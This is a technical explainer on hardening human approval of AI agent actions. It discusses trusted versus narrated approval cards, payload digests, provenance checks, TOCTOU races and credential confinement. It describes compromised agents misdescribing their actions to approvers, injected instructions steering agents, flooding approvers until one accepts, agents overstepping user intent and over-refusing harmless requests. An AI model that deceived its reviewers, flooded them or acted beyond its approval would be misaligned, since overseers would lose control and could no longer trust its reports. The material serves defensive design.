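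Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a trusted card could change an approver's decisions. They built a gateway on a separate computer that turns each tool call into a structured description, renders the card from it and runs only the stored call. They compared this card with a narrated one, whose text the agent writes. The approvers were either language models or simple programs that imitated a person, so the results don't show how often people would catch a bad request.

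In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to another address, then describes everything except the copy. The narrated card therefore gives an approver no reason to object, and all 15 language models in the test approved the email. All 15 refused it when shown the trusted card, which listed both recipients in its heading.

The larger test used 609 pairs of a legitimate task and a planted malicious one from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent claimed to be doing the legitimate task while requesting the malicious action. This deception succeeded 54% of the time with the narrated card and 3% of the time with the trusted card. All the successes with the trusted card were actions that the policy allowed without human approval.

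The simulated approver made this large apparent improvement almost inevitable, because it compared the whole card with the card that the user's task should have produced and refused if they differed. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and treat the result as an upper bound. The result shows that the trusted card contained the information needed to catch the false descriptions, but not that a person would notice it.

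A second simulated approver relied on the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time with either the trusted card or the narrated one, but only 5% of the time without the explanation. The "untrusted" label could not help because the program ignored it, and some hurried people may do the same. Developers should probably leave the explanation out unless they have a good reason to include it.

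The card also needs to show enough detail. One comparison used a third simulated approver, which missed some differences at rates the researchers had assumed. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the card showed only the payee and amount, and 6% of the time when the approver saw the full card. The agent described its action honestly in this comparison, but the short card omitted details such as an extra recipient.

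The tests with language models are less circular, because the researchers did not program the models' decisions. Fifteen models from nine vendors judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They caught 30% of the attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the trusted card. They did about equally well with or without the agent's explanation on the card, so although the explanation made the simulated approver perform worse, it may not do the same to models that read the other fields.

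The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the trusted card, and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had filled message bodies with placeholder text to avoid using real content, and the models cited this text, which appeared on the card, in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. A real card could cause similar refusals if it showed raw internal values that the reviewer didn't expect, so names and sizes on the log card should look the way they do in the company's other tools.

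With the card, the models did worst when an attacker had replaced a value with another plausible one, catching 88% of those cases. A request for `billing` when the user meant invoicing is a similar mistake.

### A second device and repeated requests

The gateway sends its card to the user's phone. Banks often do the same, and European payment rules require that the customer sees the amount and payee and that the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. But in the experiments, the phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own machine. The results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option.

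This result is narrow because none of the attacks tampered with the display on the agent's machine. If that display is trustworthy, moving the card to a phone can't make it more accurate. The phone would matter if malicious code took control of the machine, or if the company later had to prove to others that a particular person approved the deletion. If the agent is confined to an account that can't access the approval page, a card on the same machine may be enough.

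Flooding was a more serious failure. A compromised agent can send one bad request after another until the approver accepts one. This always worked against the simulated approver when the gateway had no limits. It still worked 45% to 60% of the time when the gateway allowed only one pending card per session and six calls per minute, merged identical requests, and locked the agent out after three refusals.

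Limits on the number of cards help but do not solve the problem. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts one bad card in five, and that each decision is independent. The chance of accepting at least one of *n* bad cards is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 49% for three cards and 99% for twenty. A limit reduces *n*, but the error rate falls only if the approver makes better decisions on each card. Kodathala and colleagues also tested seven agent frameworks for flooding within a single run and found no limits in any, so a developer who uses one should expect to add them.

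### Acceptable steps with a forbidden result

An approval card can describe an action accurately but omit the reason to refuse it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent follows an instruction planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable. The reviewer can see the problem only by knowing that the file contains raw invoice rows and that the user wanted only totals sent.

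The log task could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the company does keep backups of its billing logs, and the agent asks to delete both the old backups and the old originals. While both requests are pending, one card would correctly show that the originals still exist, and the other that a backup exists. A reviewer could reasonably approve both and lose the only copies. The backend can prevent this by taking pending deletions into account when it fills in the "Can be undone" line.

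Hossain and colleagues tested whether a different card would help people find such problems. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The first interface showed a short description, and the second added the action's exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of earlier events. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but connected the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

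| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Correct comprehension answers | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and event log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

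Unsafe approvals fell at every step, but the study can't establish that stating the combined effect improves on the event log. After adjustment for differences such as task type, stating the combined effect lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the event log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Each interface had only 20 participants, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were also unsafe, far more than a reviewer would normally see, so the volunteers may have been unusually suspicious.

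The table supports showing the relevant facts more strongly than it supports the new layout. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came with the change from the short description to the event log, although decisions then took more than twice as long. The new layout had no apparent benefit when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

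The statement of the combined effect also has to be correct. The study used statements prepared in advance, so the researchers separately tested the software that would produce them in practice. The software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on its summary could easily approve one of the violations it missed, so the researchers want every statement to link to the events behind it and show any gaps in the evidence.

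### Accurate cards and understood ones

A card is accurate if it matches the payload. A reviewer understands the card if they know what will happen and can tell whether the user wanted it. Programmers can test accuracy automatically by comparing cards with payloads, but testing understanding requires people. Weng's property covers only accuracy, and Weng leaves understanding to a future study.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Two-thirds of those requests were unsafe because of earlier steps that this interface didn't show, so it would be unfair to blame the reviewers for all of the approvals. But with the most complete interface, people also approved 7 of 40 requests whose problem was visible in the action itself. In a test by Anthropic, people caught a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, even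 though the approval prompt showed its text.

Reviewers may not know how much they have missed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents believed that they fully understood their agents' behaviour, while almost half of the people interviewed described partial understanding or none. Reviewing code carefully doesn't guarantee attention to the approval card. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither had a representative sample.

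No published trial appears to compare people's decisions on backend-built commands with their decisions on model-written ones. Salerno and colleagues found no earlier study of how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested people on 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user wanted. It compared approval of each action with automated review and with rules that users wrote in advance, but did not vary whether backend code or a model built the command.

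A backend-built card therefore plausibly helps human reviewers, but the benefit has not been measured. A fairly simple trial could measure it. One group of reviewers would see the `find` command and the other would see the log card, with the same wrong directory or age limit in some requests. The researchers would then count the harmful deletions each group approved and the harmless ones it refused.

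## How the command can be altered before approval

If something changes the command while the backend is building it, the approval card will show the wrong command even though it matches the payload. For the log task, the backend combines the model's two values with a directory from its configuration, a template, an environment and a list of files on disk. Anyone who can influence one of these inputs can influence the command, and a mistake in one can do as much damage as an attack.

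### Values from the model

Command injection (CWE-78 in MITRE's catalogue) happens when special characters in outside input change what a command does. If a programmer had pasted the service name into a shell string, a separator in the name would start a second command, so the name would no longer be treated only as a value. In the payload, the warning sign is that the program is a shell and one of its arguments is a whole line of text.

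An argument vector removes this weakness unless the program it starts is itself a shell. MITRE gives the example of a web application that backed up a database using a Java function that normally starts a single program. The application used it to start the Windows command shell, which then accepted several commands joined together. A developer can prevent this with a test that rejects any template naming a shell. Where a shell is unavoidable, MITRE considers correct quoting and escaping more effective than input validation, partly because a programmer who validates a hundred fields may forget one.

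Argument injection (CWE-88) happens when a value adds an option that the programmer didn't intend. Passing arguments as a vector doesn't prevent this, because most Unix programs treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. MITRE's *CWE-88* lists a Python package manager that avoided command injection when it built Git commands, but still let Git read values starting with a hyphen as options.

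Input validation can also miss this. In MITRE's demonstration, a program lists the details of a file whose name may contain only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. The programmer allowed hyphens for names like `d-e-f`, but a name that begins with a hyphen also passes, and the program treats it as an option. The schema for `delete_old_logs` has the same gap, because it allows lower-case letters and hyphens in any order. The gap is harmless there because the backend uses the service name only to look up a directory, but it could do harm if a programmer copied the field into an operation that passes the name to a program.

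The two hyphens in the log payload are one of MITRE's fixes, but some programs don't recognise them, so a programmer has to test the program in the template. Another fix is to require the first character to be a letter or number. The schema should include this rule anyway, because it takes almost no effort to add. The backend can also compare the finished payload with the template and reject any option that the template doesn't contain.

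A valid value can still be unsafe for the program that receives it. MITRE describes a flaw in PHPMailer, a library for sending email. The library checked that the sender's address was well formed before passing it to a mail program, but a well-formed address can contain spaces, so it could still add options to that program's command. The check therefore has to suit the receiving program as well as the type of value.

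### Configuration, templates and policies

The model supplies `billing`, and the configuration maps it to `/var/log/billing`. If the agent can edit the configuration with another tool, it can choose the directory, so file permissions should deny the agent's account write access. A programmer could still enter `/var/log` by mistake, but the backend can refuse to load a configuration unless every service's log directory is `/var/log/` followed by the service's name. Recording the configuration's version with each payload helps an investigator tell whether the request or the configured directory was wrong.

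A file's modification time may not show its real age. The file's owner can change it, and restoring the file from a backup or copying it to another disk may change it by accident. A recent log with an old modification time would end up in the manifest. The billing service puts a date in each file name, so the backend can compare that date with the modification time and stop if they differ.

A change to a template affects every command built from it, and a change to the policy can let an agent request operations it shouldn't be allowed to request. Both files should change only through a reviewed release. To enforce this, the backend can compute a digest of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and refuse to build a command if the digest differs from the one recorded at release. An unauthorised edit then appears in the log as a digest that matches no release.

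Checking a digest won't detect a file that was already wrong when it was released, so finding such errors takes review and tests. Santos-Grueiro audited policies for 24 kinds of action with 149 fields and reported 18 findings, half of them high-severity. Some policies accepted ordinary text as approval, and some treated a payload that could change a program's behaviour as harmless data.

### The search path and environment

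If the payload contained `rm` instead of `/usr/bin/rm`, the operating system would look through a list of directories and run the first program of that name. If someone outside the backend can change that list, it is an untrusted search path (CWE-426), and the same name could run a different program. Y-Security's *CWE-426*, a copy of MITRE's entry, names two Linux settings involved: `PATH`, which holds the list of directories, and `LD_PRELOAD`, which can make a program load an extra library. CVE Find's *CWE-426 Detail*, another copy, mentions a server that let its clients set the search path, so a client could direct the server to a program it had uploaded. The recommended fixes are to use full program paths and either hard-code the search path or let only an administrator set it.

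A full path protects only the first program. If that program starts others by their short names, the operating system still searches for them. `LD_PRELOAD` can affect even a program with a full path. The log payload therefore specifies the entire environment, which contains only `LANG=C`. Many programming languages copy the backend's own environment to each new program by default, so a setting someone added to the server for another purpose could reach `rm` without appearing in the payload. The backend should start with an empty environment and add only the settings in the template. It should also log the environment it actually used, so that any unexpected setting is visible afterwards.

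The working directory can have a similar effect. An agent that can write to the directory where `npm test` runs can change the script that the command runs. The log payload uses `/` as its working directory, and the agent can't write there. The agent must also be unable to replace `/usr/bin/rm` itself.

### Paths and links

A path can lead to a different file than its name suggests. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path, and a hard link is an additional name for an existing file. Link following (CWE-59) happens when a program opens or changes a file by name without preventing a link from leading it to an unintended target.

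In the log task, if one of the 412 files is a symbolic link, `rm` deletes the link and leaves the file it points to, so the main effect is that the card may overstate the space freed. A symbolic link higher up the path is much worse. If `/var/log/billing` were a link to the invoice archive, `rm` would delete invoices, even though every path in the manifest would look like a log. If a file has other hard links, `rm` removes only one of its names, and the contents stay on the disk until the others are gone too. A user who wanted the logs deleted because they contained customers' data would wrongly believe the data was gone.

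To make sure a file name still refers to the intended file, the backend can join the directory and file name, follow every symbolic link in the resulting path, and check that the final path is inside the service's real log directory. It has to check the joined path because, as MITRE warns, two values can each pass a check and still break the rule when combined. The manifest should contain the final path, and the backend should stop if that path differs from the expected one or if a file has more than one name.

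MITRE's *CWE-59* lists cases where partial checks failed. One program checked for symbolic links but missed hard links. A container tool checked where a link led, but the destination was another link that pointed outside the permitted directory. A file system's audit trail was misleading because it recorded the link instead of the file it led to.

To prevent this, MITRE mainly recommends limiting permissions, because someone who can't write to a directory can't replace a file in it with a link. The billing service has to write its own logs, but the agent and unrelated services don't need access. Limiting permissions also reduces the risk that a link changes after approval, which the checks above can't rule out.

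### Where a value came from

The checks described so far would accept `service: payroll` from an agent with permission to delete payroll logs, even if the agent chose that value because of text a stranger had put in a payment reference. A provenance check records whether a value came from the user or from untrusted content, and rejects the value if its source isn't allowed to set that field.

Santos-Grueiro calls the problem "authority laundering", because text that should only be evidence gains the power to choose an action. Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) prevents this by requiring that three things each have authority for the exact action before it runs: the fields that select or direct it, the effect that the receiving program will produce, and the decision to run it, including any retry. For a shell command, the authorised effect consists of a program, arguments, environment and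 working directory assembled by trusted code, plus sandbox limits.

CXI treats the user's objective, the policy and recorded approvals as trusted. It treats anything an attacker could write, such as a log or a tool's output, as untrusted. Trusted code can release a validated value from untrusted text for one field. It can also copy the text as evidence, for example into a comment, where the text carries no authority.

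The gate checks six conditions:

1. The field is in the schema, and the policy classifies it.
2. The backend has a record of everything that may have influenced the value.
3. Text copied as evidence has not gained authority over the action.
4. Any field that the policy exempts as harmless data has no effect on the receiving program.
5. Every influence on a protected field is either trusted or released for that field, and at least one of them authorises this exact value.
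6. The value and its combination with the other fields pass validation against the current trusted state.

The fifth condition concerns what influenced the model's choice, which is harder to establish than where the text came from. For example, `payroll` is in the backend's own list of services, but if text in a log led the model to choose it, CXI counts the choice as untrusted.

A backend can't identify these influences from a finished request, so CXI limits what the model sees while it writes each protected field. If the developer runs the model, the serving software can generate the field from a prompt containing only trusted material and values released for that field. If another company hosts the model, one component reads the untrusted text and extracts specific facts, and a separate component writes the field without seeing that text. In the log task, the user named both the service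 and the age, so the component that fills in the request needs only the user's sentence.

In one set of 192 cases in Santos-Grueiro's tests, checking the request's form stopped the model from using a malicious tool, but untrusted text still supplied a protected field and led to unauthorised execution every time. CXI prevented all of these executions and allowed every harmless request. Instructions to the model were less reliable. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, proposed unauthorised fields in 196 of 300 adversarial cases, and a prompt about the field policy reduced this to 67. With hosted models, the same kind of prompt reduced unauthorised proposals from 85 of 400 to none.

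The most realistic test for a coding agent used 400 tasks on code repositories. No unauthorised field, effect or action got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169, 73 produced output that the system couldn't parse, 61 lacked authorisation for their effect, and 35 ran but didn't complete the task correctly. Some of these failures would have happened without CXI, so the total doesn't directly measure how many CXI caused, but provenance checks may still make an agent less useful.

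The absence of escapes is also only as meaningful as the policies and test cases, which came from the same project. CXI's protection depends on the policy, influence tracking, validation code, evidence verification and the computer that runs the gate all being trustworthy. If the policy leaves a field unprotected or another tool can delete files without going through the gate, CXI can't protect that action. Santos-Grueiro says policies written by others still need review.

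Provenance also can't guarantee a good decision. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that an agent needs. One restricts which data can reach a tool's arguments. Another requires the agent's judgement to stay the same when someone adds irrelevant but persuasive text to the material it reads. The paper reviews 11 defences and finds that none provides all four properties. It rates CaMeL, which takes the sequence of tool calls only from the user's request, as fully controlling instructions and data flow but not protecting judgement.

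The log task would have this problem if the user asked the agent to delete the logs of whichever service was wasting the most space. The agent would have to read untrusted material to identify the service, and trusted code could then release the service's name into the `service` field. The release would establish that the service exists and that its name may go in that field, but not that the agent had chosen the right service.

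### Valid commands for the wrong resource

An agent can also choose the wrong target when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 69 routine operations, such as deleting old branches, restarting a service and shortening the time that debug logs are kept. Each operation had 32 versions of its instruction, for a total of 2,208. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect shared or production systems, but the files, tools and correct action stayed the same. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or gone further than necessary.

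The researchers tested five combinations of three models and the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with human confirmation turned off. Depending on the combination, the agent crossed at least one limit in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where it acted. Across all runs the range was 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often didn't act. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of all "runs", which overstates how often the agents crossed a limit.

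The agents also rank differently on the two measures. OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4, which acted in 83.0% of runs, had the highest violation rate of any agent across all runs, but the lowest when only runs where the agent acted are counted. An agent that rarely acts can have a low overall rate even if most of its actions are wrong.

An unclear target caused the most errors. Agents that acted changed a wrong object 9.6% of the time when the instruction named one exact object, and 75.1% of the time when it used a phrase that fitted several, such as "the old one". Agents handled vague wording about the action much better if the target was clear. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread or be irreversible (64.0% of cases) as when the impact would be low (65.5%).

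These figures don't measure how often current agents make errors in ordinary use, because two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small and the researchers deliberately made most of the instructions unclear. The tests also included no reviewer, so they show how often an agent might propose a harmful command, not how often a reviewer would approve one. A closed list of operations would probably prevent many of the overly broad commands but fewer of those aimed at the wrong target.

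The list can even lead a model to guess. If a user writes "clean up the old logs", the schema for `delete_old_logs` still requires a service and an age. A model that can't ask the user must invent both values or give up. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that an explicit tool for asking questions explains the difference, and recommend providing one. A log agent could have an `ask_user` operation, which would need no approval because it changes nothing.

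The backend can also check whether the service name came from the user. If the user wrote "invoicing" and the model requested `billing`, the backend would not find "billing" in the user's sentence and could add "service chosen by the agent" to the card. This would sometimes flag a harmless synonym, so it works better as a warning than as a reason to reject the request. The warning draws attention to a wrong choice of service, which every other check would miss.

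### Inputs and checks for the log task

| Input | Who should control it | Sign of a problem | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `service` | The user, through the model | A service that the user didn't name | Look it up in the service list, and mark it on the card if it isn't in the user's request |
| `older_than_days` | The user, through the model | File dates that don't fit the request | Enforce the permitted range and compare the value with the user's request |
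| Log directory | The staff who run the server | A directory other than `/var/log/billing` | Deny the agent write access and enforce the naming rule |
| Modification times | The billing service | A time that disagrees with the date in the file name | Compare the two before adding the file to the manifest |
| Template and policy | Programmers, through reviewed releases | A digest that matches no release | Compare digests before building the command |
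| Options | The template | An extra item that starts with a hyphen | Put two hyphens before the paths and compare the payload with the template |
| Program and environment | Programmers | A program in an unexpected directory, or an extra setting | Use the full path and build the environment from nothing |
| File paths | The billing service | A final path outside the log directory, or a file with several names | Follow every link, check the destination and deny the agent write access |

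## Keeping the approved command unchanged until it runs

At 09:00 the backend builds the payload that deletes 412 log files, and at 09:06 the reviewer approves it. If the server is busy, the deletion may not start for several more minutes. Before it starts, a bug could alter the stored payload, the agent could send a different one, or the files on the disk could change. The gate therefore needs binding, the guarantee that an approval permits only the payload it was given for.

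Programmers call the general problem a time-of-check to time-of-use race. MITRE's *CWE-367* defines it as checking the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change in between and make the check invalid. In one of its examples, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name, but by then the name may refer to a different file. The gap between check and use usually lasts a fraction of a second, but it can last minutes when a person has to read a card. MITRE suggests locking the resource before the check. That isn't practical here because the billing service can't stop writing logs while someone reads, so the backend has to check again just before it acts.

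Kodathala and colleagues simulated four problems that can arise after approval: changed arguments, a reused approval, a standing permission applied to a new recipient, and a symbolic link whose target had changed. When the approval covered a whole run or session, none of the four was ever blocked. The full gateway, which ties each approval to a digest of the action, blocked all four every time. A one-time code typed by the user didn't stop the changed arguments or the changed link, because the code isn't tied to a specific action. The researchers expected these results because they follow almost directly from the designs.

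### From approval to execution

The backend can bind the approval to the payload in six steps:

1. Write the payload in one canonical form and store it.
2. Compute a digest of that form.
3. When the reviewer approves, record the digest, the reviewer's identity, the time, an expiry time and a one-time number.
4. Before execution, mark the approval as used, in a single step that can succeed only once.
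5. Recompute the digest and recheck the facts on which the approval depended.
6. Run the stored payload and record the result.

The backend needs a canonical form because the same payload can be written in many ways, for example with its fields in a different order, and each version has a different digest. It is more dangerous for two different payloads to produce the same text, because an approval for one would then match the other. For example, if the backend joined the arguments with spaces, one file called `api old.log` and two files called `api` and `old.log` would produce the same text. JSON, a common text format for structured data, keeps list items separate, and the RFC 8785 standard fixes its field order and number format.

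Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which otherwise bound approvals well, departs slightly from the standard by formatting decimal numbers in Python's way. A checker written in another language would have computed a different digest for three of the five decimals they tried. The mismatch would cause an approved command to be refused needlessly, but it would not let a wrong command run. The log payload can avoid the problem by storing file sizes as whole numbers of bytes.

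The approval stores the hash h = H(C(p)), where C(p) is the canonical form of payload p and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The backend later runs a payload p′ only if H(C(p′)) = h. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so a match means p′ is the approved payload, as long as C never gives two different payloads the same text.

For the log task, the approval record might look like this, with shortened, made-up digests:

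```
payload digest     7d41...93e8
card digest        e60b...2c75
policy version     2026-09-14
approver           dana.reyes
approved at        2026-10-01 09:06
expires at         2026-10-01 09:21
one-time number    c58f...1a07
```

UT Austin's slides use the same 15-minute limit. The card digest follows *LEANGUARD* (2026), a design for formally verified guardrails, which also ties a confirmation to the details that the user saw. The digest lets an investigator establish later what was on the screen. The expiry time runs from the reviewer's decision, but the facts on the card date from 09:00. An unanswered card should therefore expire too, or a reviewer could approve the 09:00 file list that night.

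Marking the approval as used has to be atomic, which means that no other process can act halfway through. Suppose two worker processes pick up the same approval. If each first reads the status and then changes it, both may read "approved" and both may run the command. A database can combine the check and the change:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET    status = 'used'
WHERE  id = :id
  AND  status = 'approved'
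  AND  expires_at > :now
```

The first worker changes one row and continues, while the second changes none and stops. If the reviewer withdraws the approval before this step, the status is no longer "approved", so neither worker can run the command.

The rest of the procedure is short:

```python
def execute(approval_id, now):
    approval = mark_used(approval_id, now)    # stops if used, expired or withdrawn
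    payload = load_payload(approval.payload_id)
    if sha256(canonical(payload)) != approval.digest:
        stop("payload changed after approval")
    if not preconditions_hold(payload):
        stop("files or settings changed; prepare a new request")
    result = run(payload)
    save_receipt(approval, payload, result)
```

The agent supplies only `approval_id`. If it could send the arguments again, the backend would have to check that they matched the approved ones, and a mistake in that check could let a different command through. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway refuses the call if the agent sends arguments whose digest differs from that of the approved ones.

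### Checking the facts again

A matching digest shows that the payload hasn't changed, but the contents of the disk may have, so the program makes a second check. UT Austin's slides illustrate this check with a make-up quiz. The program confirms that the quiz is still unpublished, that the student hasn't attempted it, and that the recipient and the file are the same as before. If anything differs, the program stops and prepares a new request, because the reviewer didn't approve the action under the new conditions.

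For the log deletion, the backend should check that each of the 412 paths still leads to the same file, with the same size and modification time. It should also check that the policy hasn't changed and that any backup mentioned on the card still exists. In general, any fact on the card that could have changed the reviewer's decision should be a precondition. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has a similar rule, under which a change in policy or relevant state cancels every unused permission.

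Even this leaves a few milliseconds between the check and the deletion. When the action is on a remote system, that system can close the gap by doing the check and the change together. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do through outside services, requires the service to enforce the approved version of a resource when the approval depends on that version. In effect, the backend tells the service to change a record only if it is still version 7.

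Linux has no equivalent for deleting a file. It deletes by name, so if a program replaces a file between the check and the deletion, the replacement can be deleted instead. The backend can avoid this by moving each file to a directory where only the `log-cleaner` account can write, checking it there, and then deleting it. It would then use library calls instead of `rm`. Moving the files first may be excessive for the log task, since only the billing service and `log-cleaner` can write to the log directory, but it would be worthwhile in a directory that many programs share.

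### One extra path

Suppose something adds yesterday's log to the stored payload after the approval:

```
Approved at 09:06                      Loaded at 09:12

412 files                              413 files
...                                    ...
/var/log/billing/api-2026-08-31.log    /var/log/billing/api-2026-08-31.log
...                                    /var/log/billing/api-2026-09-30.log

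...

digest 7d41...93e8                     digest b20a...5f16
```

The digests differ, so the backend stops before it deletes anything. A digest can't show what changed, but the backend can compare the two lists if it keeps a copy of the approved manifest. Comparing digests would also detect a removed path, an extra environment setting or a different account.

The check fails if a program can change both the payload and the approval record. Computing a digest requires no secret, so the program can store a new digest that matches the altered payload. The account that writes payloads therefore shouldn't be able to write approvals. Kodathala and colleagues go further and have the reviewer's phone sign the digest with a key that the agent can't reach. An outsider can then verify that the reviewer's device signed this exact digest, even if the company's database was compromised. For an internal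 maintenance tool, separate database accounts are probably enough.

### Scripts and the files they load

If the payload runs `/opt/maintenance/compress.sh`, someone could rewrite the script after approval without changing any argument, so the digest must cover the script's bytes. MITRE lists a real case of this weakness, in which a browser could install an untrusted add-on because the file could change after the browser verified it.

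If the backend computes the digest of the script and then runs the script from its original location, the same gap remains, because the file can change between the two steps. The backend should instead copy the script to a directory where only the executor can write, compute the digest of the copy, and run the copy.

Scripts also load other files, and the one behind `npm test` may load hundreds of installed packages. A sensible limit is for the digest to cover every file that the agent, or anyone else without authority over the command, can change. Including `/usr/bin/rm` and every system library would make pending approvals fail after each routine update, with little benefit if only administrators can change those files. For `npm test`, the digest would usually have to cover the whole project folder, which is more than a reviewer can read, so a sandbox is the better protection.

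### Who holds the credential

These checks are useless if the agent can delete the logs without going through `execute`. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents made this kind of bypass more likely. A programmer who approved and merged a change on GitHub usually did both in the same login session. With an agent, the reviewer may read the change in one place while the agent's process holds the token that can merge it, so the agent can merge without the reviewer's approval.

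Their remedy is credential confinement. One small program, which they call a commit adapter, holds the credential for the irreversible action, and the agent has no other way to perform it. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

1. The steps that the workflow actually took included the required approval.
2. The approval belongs to the policy version and the set of records that the system fixed when the transaction began.
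3. The item that the adapter is about to use has the digest in the approval.
4. Any reused or automated decision meets the policy's rules for such decisions.

The design also lets the reviewer make edits. The record then holds digests of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result. In the log task, changing 30 days to 60 changes the list of files, so the backend should build a new payload and show a new card before anyone approves the payload.

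A developer can confine a credential in several ways. The system can issue a short-lived token that works for one transaction and give it only to the adapter. It can block the agent's network access to the service, except through a proxy that checks approvals. Or the operating system can hide the credential from the agent's tools. For the log task, the credential is the right to act as `log-cleaner`. The agent needs its own account that can't delete files from `/var/log/billing` or switch to `log-cleaner`.

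Many coding agents don't meet this condition. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor can restrict access to files and the network, but the terminal commands they run can typically access the user's credentials. In the Replit case, the agent had a credential for the live database, so an approval step elsewhere in the program wouldn't have stopped it.

The paper tests record-keeping but not confinement. Its check for missing or misplaced approvals made no errors on 999 synthetic workflow plans, and the stored digest was reproduced for all 252,386 recorded items tried. The case for confinement is mostly logical. An agent without the credential can't perform the action, so the developer has to establish that there is no other copy of the credential and no other route to the action.

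### A fresh token for the same action

A one-time number stops a second use of the same approval record, but it doesn't stop the backend from creating another record for the same decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The backend issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. The agent assumes that the transfer failed and asks again. The backend issues a new token under the same confirmation, and another $500 leaves the account, even though each token was used only once.

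Agents often repeat a request when they don't know the outcome of the first one. Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each action uncertain. Across 10,152 runs, the models produced 4,036 equivalent repeat requests, a rate of 39.8%. The rate was highest after a lost reply (58.0%) and lower after a timeout (46.0%), an ambiguous result (31.0%), or a restart or handover to another agent (24.0%). Ordinary work has fewer lost replies than this test, so these figures measure how models react to uncertainty, not how often repeats occur in practice. A system that tracked only token numbers issued a new token for every repeat.

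The remedy is to count uses of the decision and not of the token. Xu and colleagues define an authorisation as α = (σ, e, b), where σ identifies the action and its target, e is the particular confirmation by the user, and b is the number of times that the user allowed the action. The system must then keep three counts within that limit:

- N_issue(α) ≤ b, for the uses that the system makes available
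- N_admit(α) ≤ b, for the uses that it allows to start
- N_effect(α) ≤ b, for the effects that actually happen

Each confirmation has a permanent record, and a repeat request under the same confirmation returns that record, even if the agent has restarted. Each permitted use moves from "issued" to "prepared" to "committed", and only one process can move it from "issued" to "prepared". *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses the same principle, so presenting an approval again doesn't create another right to act.

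The third count depends on the recipient of the request. Suppose the backend crashes after sending the transfer but before recording the result. Its record shows "prepared", which could mean that the transfer was completed or that it never started. The backend can safely try again only if the bank recognises an idempotency key, a label that makes it return the earlier result instead of paying twice. Xu and colleagues found no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process when the recipient recognised such keys, but duplicates occurred when it did not. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires either that the permission check, its one-time use and the irreversible effect share one transaction, or that the recipient itself use up the permission before acting.

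Operating-system commands have no idempotency keys, so the backend has to find out what a command did before retrying it. Log deletion is easy to retry because the backend can delete whatever files remain. Retrying `restart_service` is harder because a second restart could interrupt an invoice run, so the backend should first compare the service's start time with the time of the approval. If it can't tell whether the restart happened, it should ask a person.

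If the agent repeats its request in the log task at 09:10, the cut-off moves forward by ten minutes, and the new manifest may contain a file that the old one didn't. The payload has a new digest, so searching for it wouldn't find the earlier request. The backend should use the payload digest to detect changes, and compare the user's message, the operation and its values to detect repeats. It can then return the earlier result, or tell the reviewer that a deletion for the same request has already run.

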